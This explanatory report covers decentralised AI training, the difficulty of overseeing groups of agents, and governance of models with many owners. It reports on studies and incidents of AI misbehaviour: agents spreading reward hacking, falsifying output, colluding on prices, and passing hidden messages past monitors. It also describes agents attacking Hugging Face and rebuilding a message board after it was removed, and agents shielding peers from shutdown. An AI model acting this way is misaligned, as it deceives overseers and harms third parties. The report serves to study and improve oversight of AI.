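All of these projects have spread training across several places, or were designed to, but they differ in who controls the result. None of them determines how agents coordinate.

| Project | Owners of the machines | Who controls training | Who controls the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo | One company | That company | That company, unless it publishes the model |
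| INTELLECT-1 and Consilience | Several approved contributors | Mainly the organisers | Anyone who downloads it |
| Covenant-72B | Many contributors | Mainly Covenant AI | Anyone who downloads it |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis and many contributors | Mainly Pluralis | Depends on who can obtain all the parts |

Covenant-72B came closest to decentralisation in both training and control, since strangers supplied the computing power and anyone can use the finished model. But its developers chose the data and the design, and they changed the training settings along the way, for example when progress levelled off. Contributors could leave, but they had no say in these decisions. They also needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few individuals own.

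Covenant AI left Bittensor, the network that coordinated the run, in April 2026, saying it was less decentralised than it claimed to be. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that three people officially managed upgrades to the network, but Dare alleged that Steeves made changes on his own and had stopped payments to Covenant AI's projects. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied being able to stop payments. Whoever is right, a network that anyone can join may still let only a few people change its rules.

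Pluralis-8B was more accessible, because people could contribute with consumer graphics cards. An earlier Pluralis run had attracted more than 1,700 of them, according to Pluralis. But Pluralis ran the first and last stages of the 8B model itself and saved copies of the model during training. At one point, its dashboard showed the company's own machines supplying 92% of the computing power. If Pluralis had withdrawn, the contributors would have had neither a complete model nor enough computing power to continue at the same pace.

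## Why is a group of agents harder to oversee than one, even for its operator?

A company that owns every agent in a group can stop all of them at once, but it may not find out in time that it should. Tests of single agents can miss what a group will do, and agents pick up bad practices from one another. Agents that share a job may each leave the safety checks to the others. A large group also writes far more than people can read. Oversight is even harder when the agents have different owners.

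### When acceptable actions add up to harm

Suppose a hospital in a town of 50,000 people has three agents write a public report about an unusual case. No agent may publish a detail that fits fewer than 100 residents. The first agent gives the patient's year of birth, which one resident in 60 shares. The second names the neighbourhood, where one in 50 lives, and the third gives the occupation, which one in 200 has. The details fit about 830, 1,000 and 250 people, so every agent has obeyed the rule. But if the details are unrelated, the average number of residents who fit all three is only

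50,000 × 1/60 × 1/50 × 1/200 ≈ 0.08

The patient is therefore probably the only person who fits the description, and a neighbour could work out who it is. Someone checking each agent's work separately would find nothing wrong, because the problem appears only in the finished report. Not every group produces a single result that someone can inspect in advance, though. Agents that send emails, change files and spend money may cause harm before anyone looks at their actions together.

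In *AI: the swarm is here*, Baronchelli argues that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. He compares this to banks that look sound individually but cause a financial crisis through their connections. The naming game he studied with Ashery and Aiello is a mild example, since the population developed a preference that no agent had at the start.

Anthropic found more harmful examples in an August 2026 study. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the study, reports that competing agents could collude on prices by responding to public signals, without messaging one another. Agents with conflicting tasks locked accounts and shut down programs before finding out what caused the conflict. Anthropic reports that agents work well together when one uses another like a tool, with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble treating other agents as lasting peers with their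 own goals. Testing how well an agent uses tools may therefore reveal little about how it behaves among peers.

### More effective teams with worse ethics

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep to the same ethical standards in a team as they do alone. The researchers designed 12 tasks in which good business results conflict with good conduct. In ten of them, a team of AI consultants writes a proposal for a client, and each of these ten draws on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. The agents have roles such as cost analyst or web-search intern and email each other.

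In the other two tasks, a project manager and several programmers write software. One program recommends news articles and attracts more views if it includes false ones. The other decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

A single agent running on the same model did each task for comparison. Another model scored the consultants' proposals for business value and for how well they followed the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The software's ethics score depended on the share of false articles or missed sepsis cases. The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

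| Task | Model | Difference in business score | Difference in ethics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.55 | −0.48 |
| Consulting | Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.09 | −0.14 |
| News recommendations | Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.16 | −0.15 |
| Sepsis treatment | Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

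Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a consulting task in which a bank wanted to earn more from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve people's finances. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of agents planned a campaign aimed at customers in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

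Refusals explain only about a fifth of the ethics gap between teams and single agents running on Opus 4.1. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but when Shen and colleagues left out all refusals, the gap on the original seven-point scale fell only from 2.9 points to 2.3. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the teams less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents. These raters were not experts in ethics, and their scores agreed only moderately with the model's.

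The teams may not have been better at the work itself. In consulting and sepsis treatment, they gained about as much in business value as they lost in ethics, and both differences almost disappeared with Opus 4.5. The tasks rewarded harmful choices, so a team could score higher just by being more willing to make them.

Not every model shows the gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made its teams less effective than single agents. Shen and colleagues claim only that a team can behave worse than its members in some realistic situations. They also tested 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents and found that how the agents were organised made little difference.

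### Who looks after safety?

The transcripts suggest that teams behaved worse partly because a single agent sees the whole problem, while a team member may have only a narrow assignment, such as forecasting revenue. In the consulting tasks, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow roles mostly did their part without considering the ethics.

Agents that raised concerns also had little influence. The other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent that had designed a fairly balanced way of ranking news approved another agent's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible.

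In a follow-up on two software tasks and ten consulting tasks, *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) attributes much of the gap to **diffusion of responsibility**, the psychologists' term for people being less likely to act when others could. Agents in teams were less likely to look for safety failures in the whole system. When a problem arose, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job.

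More capable models did not consistently have a smaller gap. Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another. Having agents criticise one another's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety did bring teams back to the standard of single agents, as did having a coordinator write down the safety requirements for everyone.

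Both measures give a leaderless team something like a centre, at least for safety, so the team comes to depend on one agent or document. An agent that runs on the same model as the others may miss the same problems they do. It may also be too lenient. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on tests of seven leading models by researchers at two Californian universities. The results suggest that an agent managing others may not assess them accurately if it thinks a bad review could get them shut down.

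People remain responsible for the agents they run, but they need to know what to correct. In the hospital example, replacing any of the three agents would not help, because the fault is in a rule that applies to each detail separately. Baronchelli warns that accountability can be lost between models, tools and operators.

### How one cheat becomes many

Agents can also learn bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is marked. Agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions were to report an impossible task and not to write code just to pass the tests.

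Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did in teams where they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Testing single agents would therefore have given a very misleading picture of the team. A low individual rate also offers less protection as a team grows. If 16 agents each cheat 7% of the time, independently, there is a 69% chance that at least one does. One accepted cheat may be enough to make cheating common in the team. With GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat in the team's shared record raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86%.

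Catching a cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the code cheated too. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A possible explanation is that agents learn from a teammate's cheat both that it is allowed and how to do it, and a rejection removes only the permission.

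Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted or rejected, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but to only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. As a rough guide, cheating keeps spreading if each cheater leads more than one other agent to cheat. With six neighbours, this requires only about a 17% chance of leading each neighbour to cheat.

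How far cheating spreads depends on the task and the model. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any of the experiments, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

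Starting again with fresh agents seems to reduce cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case of agents encouraging one another to break rules is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and, Baronchelli notes, had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, found about the agents' behaviour.

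OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Infobae reports that the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that over 90% of the 533 agents active at the time joined once the group had found a way in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought helping the group would be useful. The investigators found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people.

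Some of this work was probably beyond any single agent. It lasted several days, and one agent handed its work to another with a larger budget. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so the others could learn from the result, which an agent working alone couldn't have done.

The investigation was short and covered only part of what happened. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the start of their report. They relied on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, almost all from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the intrusion into its systems continued after 13 July.

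The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked, how far the breach went or whether the planned remedies were adequate. Their findings are good evidence that agents can organise themselves in this way, but not good evidence of how often they do so under ordinary conditions.

### More than people can read

One person would need about 29 working weeks to read 70,000 messages and files at one minute each. The 2.7 million messages from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes swarm would take more than 20 years. Reading a random sample helps little if the important messages are rare. If ten of the 70,000 messages reveal a plan, someone who reads 1,000 at random has about a 13% chance of finding any of them.

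The investigators therefore relied on AI agents to read the transcripts. In a post kept by The Code/X Archive, one investigator writes that the results were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing important details. The analysing agents were about as capable as the agents they studied, but each could read only a tiny part of the record, a difficulty shared by any team whose members have separate working memories.

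The record may also be unreliable. Greenblatt reports that agents deliberately falsified output in more than 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators saw were easy to notice, but more careful falsification might have gone unnoticed.

These problems make it harder to respond in time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed after the first signs of trouble before OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

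METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. The researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it could prevent later incidents but wouldn't help stop one in progress.

### The agents that objected

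Agents in a group may notice that something is wrong sooner than people do. Google DeepMind observed this in September 2026 with 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the simulated mathematics conference mentioned earlier. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, the agents worked on 71 conjectures and were told not to cheat. They had a public noticeboard, private messages and a shared library that received every accepted proof.

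In about an hour, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic marking, and within 27 minutes the group had exploited it to get the remaining 34 marked as solved. Only 14 agents cheated, five of them after some hesitation. Another 24 opposed the cheating, and 62 never noticed it.

The agents that objected to the cheating outnumbered the cheats but couldn't stop them. Nobody read the complaints channel during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library. The rules also favoured speed, because a problem closed once any agent submitted an accepted answer. Some agents began to cheat after seeing others do so without punishment.

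DeepMind's researchers argue that agents without an official channel will set up their own. They conclude that operators should provide open channels that both operators and agents can audit, along with graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes. The Indian Express quotes their call for "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels".

### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

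The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the DeepMind paper's proposal draws on Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources, or commons. The paper recommends graduated sanctions, which begin with a small penalty for a first offence and increase with repeated offences. It also recommends "collective-choice rules", which the users of a resource help to make, as in the lasting arrangements that Ostrom studied.

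The comparison fits the experiment fairly well. The unsolved problems were like fish in a lake, since each one an agent took was gone for the others. The library was more like a shared water supply, in that reading proofs didn't use it up but false proofs spoiled it for everyone. Like farmers who share a canal, the agents were also well placed to notice violations, because they read one another's work anyway.

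But farmers depend on the same canal for decades, while an agent may run for only a few hours and has little to lose when it is about to finish. A penalty affects an agent only if it changes something the agent is pursuing, such as credit for a proof or access to the library. Self-government also needs limits, since a group may organise itself well for the wrong purpose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their findings and made sacrifices for one another. If they had written their own rules, they might have punished agents that refused to help.

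The study supports its account of the problem better than its proposed solution. According to The Next Web, the same behaviour appeared in several independent runs, so it was not a fluke. Some agents clearly noticed the cheating but lacked the power to stop it. However, none of the reports describes a run with sanctions or a staffed complaints channel, so they can't show whether these measures would have worked. *A Society of Researchers* also borrows from human science, proposing similar institutions such as peer review and conferences for groups of research agents, but it doesn't test whether DeepMind's proposed sanctions would stop cheating.

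Vaid's experiments suggest that giving honest agents a way to warn others and reverse an acceptance would reduce cheating, especially if they acted early. The experiments also show a drawback of openness, because agents copied even cheats that they could see a reviewer had rejected. It may be safer to let auditors read everything but hide suspect work from other agents until someone has checked it. Vaid also recommends that operators accept code only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see.

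There is some evidence that agents without official channels create their own. Clark describes an incident in June 2026 in which OpenAI agents left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki, although they were only supposed to read the internet. Baronchelli reports that when OpenAI removed one of the message boards used in the Hugging Face incident, the agents made another. But these cases don't show that strict isolation is impossible, or that agents with an official channel would stop using secret ones. To find out, researchers could run the same group several times with official channels alone, with both official channels and sanctions, and with neither.

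### Do messages make a group easier to watch?

A group also has an advantage for oversight, because agents have to communicate to cooperate. Their messages are usually in ordinary language, which a person or program can read without access to the model, whereas a single model may reach a decision through internal calculations that nobody can interpret. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* quotes a message from the Hugging Face incident in which an agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it".

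However, the messages agents send one another may leave out what influenced their behaviour. Laurmaa, who works for the security company Check Point, describes an experiment in which an agent needed a file from a folder it was not allowed to open. It could read updates from ten teammates, which the researchers had written. When teammates encouraged it to break the rule, it did so in between 9% and 17% of runs, down from 33%. When it saw eight teammates change course, it broke the rule in 98% of runs, up from 44%. The agent broke the rule more than 400 times but never gave a teammate as the reason.

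Someone who read that agent's explanations or searched the messages for persuasion would have missed the influence of its teammates. Comparing runs with different teamm

updates revealed the effect. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, agents often wrote that they were copying a cheat because the record had accepted it. Messages and explanations are therefore useful clues, but operators also need experiments to establish what caused the behaviour.

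Agents' messages may also contain only a small part of their reasoning. Most of what the Navier–Stokes agents wrote was probably their own reasoning, which a monitor would miss if it read only the messages. If agents write out their reasoning, a monitor can read that too, as it could with a single agent.

Penalising agents for what a monitor finds in their text can make that text less informative. Vaid cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a model during training whenever a monitor detected plans to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. Operators who penalise agents during training for their messages to one another might get the same result.

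Monitoring is most useful when agents have a reason to report problems and someone reads the reports in time. In DeepMind's experiment, agents described the flaw and suggested repairs, but the researchers read the reports only after the run.

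## How can AI be governed when many parties train and run it?

Current AI laws work best when one company trains a model, offers it as a service and can switch it off. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can switch it off everywhere. Training over the internet is a smaller problem for now, because the runs are small and the projects have organisers whom regulators can contact. Agents with different owners can also cause harm together, even when every owner follows the rules.

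### What the laws take for granted

Under the European Union's AI Act, the main duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name or trademark. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

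The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information that August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some covered security, outside testing and monitoring, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

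Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. It covers "frontier models", whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. California and New York use the same threshold, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From 2028, these companies need a safety framework and an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the developer is based.

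Regulators can apply these laws only if they can identify a developer and add up the operations. The European power of recall also requires a developer that can get its model back. Both thresholds count only the operations used in training, so ten thousand agents running on a small model add nothing to its total.

### Who is the developer, and how much did it train?

A shared training project can still have a legal provider. The law firm Freshfields explains that when several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself. In internet training projects so far, companies such as Covenant AI and Pluralis have acted as coordinators, organising the projects and making most of the decisions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also defines a developer broadly, as anyone who "trains, or initiates the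 training of" a frontier model, including a group of people acting together. This definition comes from a version of the bill that predates the governor's signature.

A network with no company behind it, whose anonymous contributors vote on every change, would be much harder to regulate. A regulator might treat the contributors as a group, but would still have to find them and decide what each one is responsible for. The network might also have no revenue. In the same version of the bill, smaller developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. But the main fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers.

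Such a network is still hypothetical at the scale these laws cover. Covenant-72B, the largest downloadable model trained over the internet, took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train. That is enough to make it general-purpose under the European rule of thumb, but only about a twentieth of the European systemic-risk threshold and a two-hundredth of the Illinois threshold. If internet training kept growing 20-fold per year, the largest run would pass the European systemic-risk threshold in about a year and the Illinois threshold in less than two, though growth may well slow before then.

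Small modifications already make it hard to add up the computation used to train a model. The Commission treats a company that adapts someone else's model as a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. If ten teams adapt a model one after another, each adding a tenth of the original computation, they double the total but none becomes a provider. The Commission might still act, because its guidelines aren't legally binding and leave room to judge each case.

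In Illinois, the compute total includes both the original training and any later fine-tuning (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). A small group that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model might therefore count as a frontier developer, though not as a large one.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those would be well behind the frontier, while better training methods might keep a dangerous model below the threshold. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps, but only after someone has noticed the model.

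### Models nobody can recall

Under the European rules, developers who publish their models under a free and open-source licence have fewer duties. For example, they may not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

However, regulators have most of their influence before a model is released. Afterwards, the Commission could ask the developer to take it down, and large hosting sites would probably remove it too. But if people have downloaded 100,000 copies and delete 99.9% of them, 100 remain, and any one of these is enough to put the model back online.

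Regulators can still make a harmful product harder to find. In December 2026, the EU began to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading. This can work against apps that need many ordinary users, but it would do little to stop a few skilled attackers who already have a model's parameters.

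Nobody can undo the release of a model's parameters, so waiting can be worthwhile even when the model seems safe. As a compromise, a developer could offer the model as an online service first and publish the parameters only after some months without serious misuse. Outside researchers would have to wait longer for full access, and the delay would achieve little if another developer released a comparable open-weight model in the meantime.

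### Agents nobody can switch off

An agent may lack a responsible operator even if everyone knows who developed its model. Evans and colleagues mention OpenClaw, an open-source platform that already lets people run persistent agents on a computer. If such an agent uses an open-weight model, the model's developer can't stop it. But every agent needs a computer, and the computer's owner can turn it off after finding out what is running on it.

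Suppose an operator starts copies of an agent on rented machines in five countries, gives them money for the rent and stops supervising them. If one hosting company closes the agent's account, the copies elsewhere keep running and could rent a replacement. No company can shut down more than its own part of the network. This scenario is still mainly a projection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI could stop them.

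An Illinois bill covers the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The bill makes the developer responsible for reporting, but a developer may not know what copies of its open-weight model are doing.

### When agents have different owners

Agents can cause trouble for one another even when each has a responsible owner. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents fail.

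**Miscoordination** occurs when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The conflicting rules made failure likely, but developers in different countries could easily create the same conflict by accident. Something similar could happen in public debate if several fact-checking groups each sent agents to correct the same rumour and their automated replies crowded out the human discussion.

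**Conflict** occurs when agents with different goals reach a worse result than they could have reached by cooperating. For example, AI assistants might move their owners' savings whenever another bank looked slightly better. Each assistant would be doing its job, but millions of them could start a bank run. Hammond and colleagues also describe tests in which agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even agents using the most advanced of the 15 models tested exhausted the resource in nearly half of the cases.

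**Collusion** is cooperation that people don't want. In 2017, many German petrol stations began to use price-setting software that was much simpler than today's agents. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition, which suggests that the programs had adapted to keep prices high. Competition law may not cover such a case, because programs can do this without communicating or intending anything.

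Making each agent obey its owner wouldn't prevent conflict or collusion. The petrol stations' software may have done exactly what its owners wanted, at their customers' expense.

### Swarms in public debate

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of deliberate harm in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied styles, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. One person could use such a swarm to run thousands of accounts.

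A major concern about AI swarms is false consensus. People often adjust their opinions to what others seem to think, and a reader may count a thousand accounts that always agree as a thousand opinions, though by the effective-number formula for voters they amount to one. Swarms could also harass journalists or officials until they withdraw from public life.

AI models are also a target. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that hardly anyone visits. Schroeder and colleagues think these articles are meant mainly for the software that collects text for training language models. If so, one party's agents could change what another party's model learns.

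The evidence that swarms could change an election is much weaker. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes some of the limits on campaigns run by people, but they say the harms depend on how platforms and politicians respond. Baronchelli, a co-author, adds that the Hugging Face incident shows that agents can coordinate, not that swarms have manipulated voters.

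Schroeder and colleagues recommend looking for suspicious coordination instead of judging whether posts are true. This means nobody has to decide what is true, but real political movements also produce bursts of similar posts. Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 1% of them belong to a swarm. A detector that catches 95% of the swarm and wrongly flags 1% of real users would flag 9,500 swarm accounts and 9,900 real people. They therefore want outside audits of such systems and a way to deal with false alarms.

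### Proposals and their costs

The table lists five proposals for governing agents and models that have many owners.

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Cost in privacy and openness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and registration for agents | Platforms, banks and other services that turn away unregistered agents | People may have to prove they are human, which endangers anonymity |
| Liability for deployers | Courts and insurers | Deployers keep detailed records, and may avoid open models or unknown partners |
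| Controlled markets with circuit breakers | The operator of each market, supervised by a regulator | The operator can see every deal and exclude newcomers |
| Rules for chip and cloud suppliers | Governments, through a small number of suppliers | Suppliers must report on customers, including small research groups |
| Several overlapping regulators | National, state and professional bodies | More officials see sensitive data, and small developers face more rules |

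**Registration** works best where a service can refuse anyone who hasn't registered. An electricity market, for example, could require every bidder to name a legally responsible owner and pay a deposit. The market wouldn't need to know which model a bidder used because, as in the courts that Evans and colleagues describe, the role would matter more than who fills it. Registering the owner makes more sense than registering each agent, since agents can make copies of themselves.

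Registration is less useful on social media because the operators of malicious swarms won't register. People could instead prove they are human. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people have no identity documents, that criminals can take over verified accounts, and that dissidents and whistleblowers rely on anonymity. They suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously, with repeated checks to catch stolen accounts. This protects users only if whoever checks their identity can't connect it to their posts.

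**Liability** gives deployers a reason to be careful, but only if someone can identify them and they can pay. Suppose an operator with $50,000 runs an agent that causes $10 million in damage, and investigators have a 20% chance of tracing the operator. The operator's expected cost is $10,000, a thousandth of the damage. Compulsory insurance would help compensate victims and give insurers a reason to inspect agents, but it would not help against operators who stay anonymous.

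Courts would also have to divide responsibility when agents cause harm only in combination. They could make every deployer involved liable for all the damage, so that victims don't have to prove which agent was at fault. But companies might then refuse to let their agents deal with agents that have small or unfamiliar owners.

**Controlled markets**, which Tomašev and colleagues propose, could stop some failures before they spread by using circuit breakers, which pause trading when something unusual happens, as stock exchanges do after sudden price changes. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. A rule that paused sales once a price reached ten times its usual level would have stopped them much earlier. The same rule would not have caught the high prices at the German petrol stations, because prices can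 stay too high without rising tenfold.

Agents may also bypass a control, as OpenAI's agents did when they replaced a message board that the company had removed. A market operator would therefore have to test whether agents could make deals outside the market.

**Rules for suppliers** are attractive because a few companies make and rent out most advanced chips. They work well against a large training run in one place, but less well against one spread across many sites. Covenant-72B used roughly 135 chips at a time. With similar chips and the same amount of time, a run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 2,800 chips, or 350 sites with eight each. If cloud companies reported only their largest customers, such a run would go unreported. Requiring reports on every customer with eight chips would catch it, but also cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

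Supplier rules have even less effect on people who run finished models, since many such models fit on a consumer graphics card. Governments could monitor personal computers, but this would severely reduce everyone's privacy.

A large developer may already have to satisfy **overlapping regulators** in the EU and several American states. If one authority is slow or gives in to political pressure, another may still act. The Illinois bill reduces duplication by letting developers follow federal rules instead, if the state has recognised them as equivalent. But overlapping regulators can leave gaps if each assumes another is responsible, like agents that leave the safety checks to one another.

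### Would many watchers see more than one?

Supporters of decentralised AI can reply that central oversight has failed too. OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. In November 2026, European Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the EU had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies don't always know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information.

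Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the European Commission was considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over cyberattacks. The investigations might begin in December or January. The attacks happened during tests, and the law has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

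Several organisations watching independently could notice problems that one would miss. If each of four organisations has a 40% chance of spotting a problem, and they work separately, there is an 87% chance that at least one will spot it. But if all four rely on the same report from the developer, the chance may be no better than 40%. Schroeder and colleagues propose a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would share evidence about influence campaigns and publish verified incident reports, while governments would remain responsible for penalties. Evans and colleagues also propose that branches of government use AI to check one another. For example, a court's AI could review the risk assessments of a government department's AI.

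AI monitors are independent only if they don't share blind spots or cooperate with the agents they watch. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26% of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-3.5 managed this 18% of the time, so more capable models may be better at hiding messages.

Watchers also need access, and someone has to be able to act on what they find. Hugging Face alerted the authorities before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, but investigators needed OpenAI's transcripts, and OpenAI had the power to shut the agents down. If agents ran on a network that no single party controlled, watchers would have to convince each hosting company separately, while the agents could keep moving to new machines.
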